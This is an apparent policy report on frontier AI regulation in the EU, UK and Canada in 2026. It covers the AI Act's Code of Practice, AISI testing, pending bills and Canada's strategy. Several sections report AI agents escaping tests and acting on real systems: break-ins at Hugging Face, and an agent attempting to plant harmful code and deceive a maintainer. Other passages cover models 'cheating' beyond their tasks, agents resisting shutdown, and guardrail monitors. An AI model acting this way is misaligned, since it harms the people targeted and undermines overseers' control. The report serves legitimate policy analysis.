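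A signatory first writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers, defined partly by what a model can do, and states which tiers the signatory would accept and with what safeguards. Before releasing a model, the signatory sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

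Letting each company set its own tiers is the weak point, because two signatories could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions while both following their own frameworks. The AI Office can challenge a lax framework, but it needs enough expertise to recognize one.

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. The Act still binds Meta and any Chinese company that sells a covered model in Europe, though not signing may spare them some of the Code's more detailed requirements. For instance, Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation, but the requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the Code.

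### The Commission's powers and first cases

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, points out that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is itself an offence.

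That is a large change from the spring, when the Commission depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. Anthropic did not agree to share Mythos until June.

The AI Office is small for this work. Of its 140 staff members, 40 work on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Commission announced another 38 posts just before enforcement began.

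The European Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent two sets of formal information requests. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content or joined informal talks about complying, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine models itself.

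The hardest case concerns agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly left it connected to the internet. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters that the companies do report incidents. But *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) also quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are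 doing.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, it had asked many questions but had not fined anyone.

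### Whether the Act covers a test

A fine over the escapes may depend on whether the Act covers them. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that models used only for such work fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model, so some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over the incident.

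The other side can cite Article 55, which covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the European Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's *General FAQ* also counts a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work essential to a product the developer sells, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. Other internal uses are exempt, but the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

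The Commission's argument is strong for a model that customers could already buy when it escaped, because the exclusion covers only work before release. The argument is much weaker for a separate research model that the company never meant to sell. The Commission could argue that such a model was a stage in developing a later product, but a court might decide that this reading would leave the exclusion with no effect. If the companies win, EU law will have much the same gap for internal models as China's.

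The Commission has at least prepared other ways to learn about internal models. Its whistleblower tool lets employees of AI companies report suspected violations confidentially. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement. The panel's members include Bengio and Javier Del Ser, the Spanish expert in the Millennium Project's study.

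### What the Omnibus postponed

The EU has delayed only part of the AI Act. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which are products for particular sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. These rules now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

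The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. If an employer buys a recruitment tool built on an OpenAI model, the rules for the tool do not apply yet, but OpenAI's duties for the underlying model already do. For anyone worried mainly about AGI, the postponed rules matter less than these duties. The Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

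### Regulating models built elsewhere

*EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) calls the Commission the world's most prominent regulator of AI, but nearly all the models covered by its strictest rules come from America or China. Critics object that Europe is writing rules for an industry it doesn't have, and that developers can ignore the rules or leave the European market. Defenders usually reply that developers want to sell in Europe. Foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU, and Righini says that being based in America does not put them beyond the regulator's reach.

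There is some evidence that developers have changed their conduct. Most leading American companies signed the Code, which commits them to frameworks and reports that the AI Office can check, and they also send the office incident reports. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos weeks before access became compulsory, but this is weaker evidence of the law's effect because the British AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos without any such law. A duty alone may achieve little. When about 30 companies received requests about their training content, the duty covering that content had applied to new models for a year, with no penalty for ignoring it.

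Some companies have kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 denied people and companies based in the EU the rights to its image-reading models. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, but its main complaint was about using Europeans' data for training, which data protection law governs. No developer has clearly withheld a frontier model because of the duties on systemic risk. A company may also delay a European launch for several reasons and publicly blame the rule it most wants repealed.

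Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views on whether European rules improve models sold elsewhere. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and provide the full paperwork only in Europe, so the rules need not spread as EU privacy law did. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both are probably right, but about different duties. A company has little reason to train a less safe model for Americans, but it can easily submit its incident reports only to the EU.

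Anton Leicht, a policy researcher cited in the same paper, doubts that the EU can enforce its rules against frontier developers for long. He thinks foreign technology laws worked best when few politicians were paying attention, and that Washington now treats control over AI development as a strategic matter. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law. The fine suggests that the Commission is willing to anger Washington in at least some cases. Banning a model that European businesses use every day would be a much bigger step, because it would hurt those businesses as well as the developer.

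Restricting market access also offers only limited protection, even if the EU has the political courage to do it. A developer banned from selling a model in Europe can still run it in California, and an escaped agent can attack a European server from there. The threat of losing sales may make the developer more careful, but it gives the EU no direct control over the model.

### Rules or capacity

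Europeans have argued about whether rules should be their priority since before the Act passed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and the two sides compromised on the systemic-risk tier. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The EU later granted a shorter delay for high-risk systems and none for general-purpose models.

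People on this side fear that regulation will leave Europe permanently dependent on foreign developers. A company like Mistral has less money for lawyers than Google, and a continent without frontier developers has fewer engineers who understand what it is regulating. It also has less to bargain with if an American company or the American government cuts off access to a model.

Those who want stronger rules answer that Europe lags because it has less capital, fewer advanced chips and expensive electricity, none of which a weaker AI Act would change. They also doubt that simply being European would make a company safer than an American one. Del Ser took a position between the two sides in 2023, when he thought the draft Act suited existing AI but not AGI.

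In October 2025 the Commission's Henna Virkkunen presented plans to bring AI into Europe's main industries and make the EU "a true AI Continent" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). Earlier that year the Commission had announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would have roughly 26 times as many processors as Mistral used for its newest model, though the chips would probably still be American designs.

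A few dozen more inspectors would cost very little compared with €20 billion, so money is not the main conflict. The systemic-risk duties apply to few European companies, though they could apply to Mistral. Schwab and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that Mistral's models were below California's threshold, but the EU's threshold is ten times lower. Mistral signed the Code in the same month that its chief executive asked for the pause, so it apparently thought it could accept those duties. Public investment may create a more awkward problem later if the Commission helps pay for a European frontier model and then has to decide whether it is safe enough to stay on the market.

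## The United Kingdom: government testing without a frontier AI law

The EU's AI Act binds British developers only when they sell in the EU, and Parliament has passed no equivalent. The government relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models with their developers' consent, and on existing regulators, which oversee AI in their own industries.

### The case for testing first

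Supporters of this approach think a country that doesn't own the leading developers can still influence them by understanding their models unusually well. A company has reason to give access to testers who may find dangers its own staff missed, and other governments have reason to listen to whoever has the results. Britain has paid for this expertise, and AISI's budget is roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

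Supporters also say that testers can adapt faster than legislators. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking exercises, and two years later they could do work that takes professionals days. AISI could replace its tests when they became too easy, without waiting for Parliament to amend a law.

Ministers have combined testing with light regulation. In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, told MPs that the government was building up AISI, developing an industry to check AI independently, and regulating "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. In a June speech, Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposed a single AI regulator and said existing regulators should apply common principles while respecting their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for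 AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

The argument about speed is a good reason to keep the details of tests out of statute, but a weak reason to have no statute. A short law could give AISI the right to examine any frontier model and let the institute choose the tests. Regulation at the point of use also misses internal models like the one behind the Hugging Face incident.

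### How the AI Security Institute works

AISI is a research organisation inside government that tests models for dangerous skills, weak safeguards and failures to follow instructions. Developers sometimes let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so it can measure what the model can do without them.

It publishes many of its results, including a report on trends in frontier AI. It also studies "cheating", in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks rules it was given. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarises its finding that as models become more capable, their cheating could become more damaging and harder to detect.

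AISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or make a developer fix the problems it finds. Such limits are common outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the 20 jurisdictions they mapped lacked the power to act on its findings.

American policy may also affect AISI's access to models. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government said AISI was evaluating the latest models after working with developers and the US government. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* says the institute had "once again" received access to major American models before release. The wording suggests that access had lapsed, and Washington presumably had some influence over restoring it.

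The institute was founded around the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, days after Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

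AISI mostly kept its focus on AGI risks after the name change, although the new name suggested otherwise. It continued to study whether people can control advanced models, and this work produced its most alarming results of 2026. It pulled back from discrimination and other questions of rights.

### The simulated network attack

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company's network. The simulation has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

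In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

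A month later, a newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be luck. The second result is harder to dismiss because no model had completed that simulation before.

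The findings influenced official advice more than the law. AISI urged organisations to install security updates, restrict access to their systems and keep proper logs, and it planned harder simulations with active defences. Anthropic came under no new legal duty. The government already had a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill before Parliament, but it mainly concerns the organisations that attackers target.

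### The July runs

The AI Security Institute made its other major finding of the year by accident, while comparing two simulations in late July. The comparison involved 122 runs with seven models. The institute's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The five other models took none. The actions were not independent, because most came from one agent's sustained effort. In the worst case, that agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

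AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, so they had not broken out, as OpenAI's agents had that month. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. That could well lead an agent to try something drastic, but AISI says it doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people. AISI is unsure how far they understood that their targets were real.

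The institute's response was mixed. It stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, whereas OpenAI's staff had let their evaluation continue after a warning in June. But the alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and it came from general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the test. AISI acknowledges that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved.

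The institute has since tightened its network controls and begun adding live monitoring. It is checking past tests for similar behaviour and plans an independent review by METR, an American evaluation group. The incident added to the pressure for legislation, though the larger break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models probably mattered more. The incident also weakened the claim that careful testers can safely replace regulators, because it showed that the testers needed some oversight themselves.

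### The bill that has not appeared

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By October 2025 the consultation on the bill was late. A witness whose evidence Parliament published that month expected the bill to be very narrow, because the government had said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

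One reason is fear of losing investment. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration and partly because they worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government's hopes for growth also depend on AI. In June 2026 it said in its *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) that it wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

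The same document says people will adopt AI widely only if they are confident it is safe, which gives supporters of a law their own economic argument. The threat that companies will leave is also a stronger argument against limits on training than against mandatory testing. A developer could avoid a training limit by moving a laboratory abroad, but it would still be subject to a duty to let AISI examine any model it sells in Britain.

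A week after the September update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill. The committee wants the bill to create a single statutory body that can set codes of practice and punish companies, impose heavier duties for riskier systems, and ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* quotes the committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, saying that no country's approach to AI is fit for purpose. The deadline for a government reply passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

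In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concentrates on the most capable models and identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including no right of access to models, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to stop unsafe development. Under the proposal, as described in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could block releases and pause risky training and tests.

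Keeping the regulator separate from AISI is sensible after July. If AISI were the regulator, it would have to investigate its own accidents, and developers might be less open with testers who could fine them. But a new body would compete with AISI for a small number of experts.

Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, replied that his plans contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers. She added that even incident reporting might be required only of the victims of an attack.

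### Limits on superintelligence

Some parliamentarians want to ban the most advanced systems. In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can overpower or get round human authorities. It would also let officials monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that might help someone build superintelligence.

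This definition covers both a system that has escaped human control and one that obeys an owner who wants to defeat the state, a case the Millennium Project's definition leaves out. Its practical weakness is that nobody can be sure a system meets it until the system is already dangerous. Regulation would therefore depend mostly on the rules on precursors, and officials would have to decide how much computing power or automated research is too much.

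The bill has little chance of passing. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says this one was due for its second reading on 13 November and lacked government support. The government has also rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off a model in an emergency. Such a power would work on data centres in Britain but not on copies of the model running elsewhere, so the bill's supporters also want an international ban. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that Britain should lead the negotiations and that AISI could enforce the ban at home.

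Experts with careers in Britain also disagree about such limits. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the London safety company Conjecture, holds views close to those of the bill's supporters. In *The Compendium* (2024), which he wrote with ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and others, he argues that the companies' race will probably end in human extinction, a view similar to that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, is more moderate. At Davos in January 2026, he said a somewhat slower pace would help society get AGI right, but that slowing down would require international coordination. He therefore has little reason to support a limit that applies only to his London laboratories.

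The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, and his early warnings helped make superintelligence a serious subject. His 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* nevertheless finds a strong case for developing it quickly. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone now alive will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

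His conclusion depends heavily on counting only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would give extinction much more weight and usually accept a longer delay. Leahy could also object that a pause just before deployment comes too late if the model can already escape from its developer, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Burnham's guardrails

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and at first showed little interest in AI, but on 30 November he told senior MPs that the technology was at a "tipping point". A cyber-attack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet identified the attackers.

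AISI's directors had also written to him. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they remained highly uncertain. They were concerned that companies now use AI to build their next models. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, they reported that an average OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days' worth of agents' work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own measurements, and shortages of computing power or data could slow progress. The directors also said that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, so governments may learn too late what the models can do.

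The letter and the attack seem to have moved Burnham more than either of AISI's published findings did. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), thinks the delay reflects badly on Burnham. Flexible oversight can change quickly only if the people in charge are paying attention.

Burnham is creating a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails Burnham wants G20 countries to accept during Britain's presidency in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence.

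The guardrails are aims for an international agreement. They overlap with the business committee's proposals on reporting and independent checks, but the announcement did not include a British frontier AI bill. AISI is drafting voluntary standards on monitoring models, openness about automated research and managing risk. On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. The British government had no power to order that delay, or to extend it if AISI thought six weeks was too short.

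## Canada: safety science and the interests of a middle power

Yoshua Bengio in Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto did much of the work that made modern neural networks possible, and both now warn that people could lose control of AI. The Canadian government has funded Bengio's research but has been slower to write rules that reflect his warnings, and Canada has no law on advanced AI. Like Britain, it has a public institute that studies frontier models but cannot order developers to do anything.

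### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, thinks the greatest danger comes from agents. A system that pursues goals has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve them once it is off. In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his co-authors propose "Scientist AI", a highly capable system that has no goals of its own and only explains and predicts. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in Montréal that June, is trying to build it.

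The Scientist AI design has two parts. One produces theories that might explain the data and estimates how likely each is to be true. The other answers questions by weighing the predictions of all the plausible theories, so it should express doubt when they disagree. Today's language models learn to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people rate highly, which can reward flattery and deceit. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its training data only as evidence that somebody wrote it. It would have to work out whether the sentence was true or the writer had another reason for writing it.

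Scientists could use such a system to form and test hypotheses. Companies could also use it as a guardrail on their agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if it exceeded a set limit. This guardrail might have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking out of their sandbox in July. But OpenAI had switched off some of its filters for that test, so the guardrail would have helped only if the company had left it on.

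The plan has weaknesses. Anyone with access could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. The guardrail also has to understand the agent's plans, which may be difficult if the agent is much more capable. And companies are unlikely to replace agents, which customers will pay for, with a system that only answers questions, so they are more likely to adopt the guardrail than the rest of the plan.

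In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to $300 million for this work, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) puts Canada's share at $150 million.

Bengio also worries about who would control a powerful AI that did obey people. In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he developed the idea of multinational laboratories that also appears in his answers to the Millennium Project. These non-profits would form a network to study safety and develop defences against rogue AI. A single national laboratory could give one government the means to dominate everyone else. With several laboratories, the others could respond if one lost control of its system or fell into the wrong hands, but thieves would also have more places from which to steal a dangerous model. LawZero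 now has money from two governments, but that does not amount to joint oversight, and $300 million is small compared with the €20 billion the EU plans for its computing centres.

### Hinton's proposals

Hinton doubts that people can dominate a system much more intelligent than they are. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Bengio would build AI without goals, but Hinton expects companies to build agents with goals anyway and wants their strongest goal to be caring for people.

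He admitted he didn't know how to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that training rewards behaviour that looks caring, which a model could learn without caring about anyone.

His proposals for governments are easier to act on. He has suggested that companies use about a third of their computing power for safety research, up from the small fraction he believes they use now. A regulator could measure the computing power, but would also have to decide what counts as safety research. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also improves the product.

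In Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton called for a network of national institutes to study how to keep AI from wanting to take over. He expects little cooperation on cyber-attacks because governments' interests conflict there, but no government wants to lose power to a machine. He thinks countries could share methods for making AI benevolent without revealing how they make it more intelligent. This is a promising basis for cooperation between rivals if the two kinds of research can be kept separate. That has not always been possible, because the training that made chatbots more polite and obedient also made them commercially successful.

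### Putting growth and ownership first

Other prominent Canadians have different priorities. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Toronto developer Cohere, objects to putting a number such as 10% on the risk of extinction. CityNews quotes him calling such figures a "gut vibe check" presented as measurement. He also opposes Amodei's request for relief from competition law, which he thinks would let a few Silicon Valley companies write rules that keep out rivals. Cohere is one of those rivals, so he has an interest in the matter, but his concern is reasonable. His objection to the numbers is also fair, though a risk that nobody can calculate may still be large.

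Jim Balsillie, the former head of BlackBerry, is more concerned with who owns the technology. In spring 2026 he told MPs that Canada had not "gotten out of the locker room" in the AI race. Global News' *Canada hasn’t yet left the ‘locker room’ in AI race, experts warn* reports that he was especially angry about a data centre in Ontario. Cohere had hired an American company, CoreWeave, to run it, with the help of $240 million in federal money meant for sovereign computing. Balsillie said the profits would go to CoreWeave and the data stored there would be covered by the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies. He wants strong rules on privacy and online harms as well as Canadian ownership.

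### From a failed bill to a national strategy

Canada came close to having a general AI law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to $25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue. In 2023 the government proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems. But the bill left many details to later regulations, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

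Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, does not want the bill revived. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (2026), he told MPs that it was a rushed response to pressure to "do something" and largely copied an EU approach that had failed to win broad support. He would begin with a new privacy law and an AI Transparency Act. Geist says Bengio, who testified at the same hearing, got most of the questions.

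Some institutions have outlasted the bill. The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and has since renamed it the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said one body runs the institute's academic research and another does research the government requests. The expert did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority was commercialising the technology. The expert also said Canada's voluntary code has little influence because major frontier developers have not signed it.

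Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025, soon after winning the election. In his first speech in the job, Solomon said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. The national strategy, *AI for All*, followed on 4 June 2026 with more than $2 billion in spending, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). The safety institute gets $50 million.

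*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It also promises up to 250,000 jobs from adoption, nearly $200 billion in extra output and a "world-leading" supercomputer by 2031. The government argues that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

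The strategy also says Canada is home to one of a handful of "frontier model companies", presumably Cohere. That label is generous, because Schwab and colleagues put Cohere below California's threshold for a frontier model, and Cohere's best model is far behind the leading ones.

### Parliament in 2026

The year's main bill, C-34, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, reduce harmful content and have procedures for users at risk of suicide or violence. A new digital safety regulator would take about 18 months to set up, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. The harms the bill addresses are serious, and Canadian families have lost children, but it would do little about models that companies use only internally.

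Parliamentary committees have also concentrated on existing uses of AI. For example, the House heritage committee wants AI-generated content to be labelled and developers to get creators' consent before training on their work (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says*). By December, MPs from several parties were interested in creating a permanent House committee on AI (Legree, 2026, *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*). Such a committee could give superintelligence the regular attention it gets from some British parliamentarians. At a September conference, Solomon avoided saying whether he believed AI posed an existential risk, saying, "We take all the risks seriously."

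### How Canada scored zero

In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues gave Canada a score of zero in one comparison of twenty middle-power jurisdictions. The score measures how governments define general-purpose AI, so a zero does not mean that Canada has no rules. The researchers listed six characteristics of general-purpose AI and gave a jurisdiction one point for each that appears in at least one of its official definitions.

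| Characteristic | EU | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large scale | Yes | No | No |
| Performs a variety of tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trained on vast unlabelled data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foundation for other AI systems | Yes | No | No |
| Advanced compared with other models | Yes | Yes | No |
| High potential impact, from its reach and risks | Yes | No | No |
| **Score** | **6** | **3** | **0** |
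| Number of definitions | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Canada's only definition is in non-binding guidance. It describes generative AI by the kind of content a system produces, such as text or images, and scores zero because it mentions none of the six characteristics. Switzerland also scores zero, but because it has no definition.

The score is a poor guide to how strict a country's rules are. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates both get 4, although Korea has binding duties for developers and the Emirates' definitions appear only in guidance and other non-binding documents. The researchers also acknowledge that they drew the six characteristics partly from the EU's AI Act, which gave the EU an advantage.

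A separate part of the study, more informative about Canada, looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Canada has some provisions on the first three but no duty to report incidents. The study covers only published civilian rules up to 30 July 2026, so it leaves out defence policy and informal pressure on companies, both of which could matter a good deal. It also doesn't examine whether anyone follows the rules.

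Canada could create the missing reporting duty fairly easily. It already has an institute that could receive the reports, and Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close such gaps without waiting for an international agreement.

### The case for a coalition

An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California could damage a hospital in Halifax, but Canada can't license the developer or inspect the laboratory. Most countries have this problem, and many people who worry about it think middle powers should pool their talent, chips, markets and diplomatic influence. Carney argued more broadly at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should act together rather than bargain alone with great powers. The national strategy promises a "strategic multilateral alliance" to make Canada less reliant on others for AI.

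Talent is the easiest of these to share, as the joint funding for LawZero shows. Chips are harder to share. Middle powers control an essential part of the supply chain through Taiwan's factories and the machines that the Dutch company ASML supplies to chipmakers. But Taiwan depends on American military support, and Washington has influence over the sale of ASML's machines because they contain American technology. Sharing computing centres is a more realistic plan than threatening to withhold chips. Canada could contribute researchers and a cool climate, though its electricity grid currently has little spare power for large data centres.

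A market rule shared by several countries might also help, because a developer could ignore an incident-reporting duty imposed only by Canada more easily than one imposed by twenty countries. In September, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway and South Africa, told the UN that frontier models pose serious risks. They want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, as Karadeglija reported.

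Carney has also proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon said the new board would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He had discussed it with G7 ministers, but it had not yet been set up. The comparison with the financial board is limited because the United States is a member of that board, whereas Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI on the day of the UN statement. Without American support, the new board could test American models only if their developers agreed.

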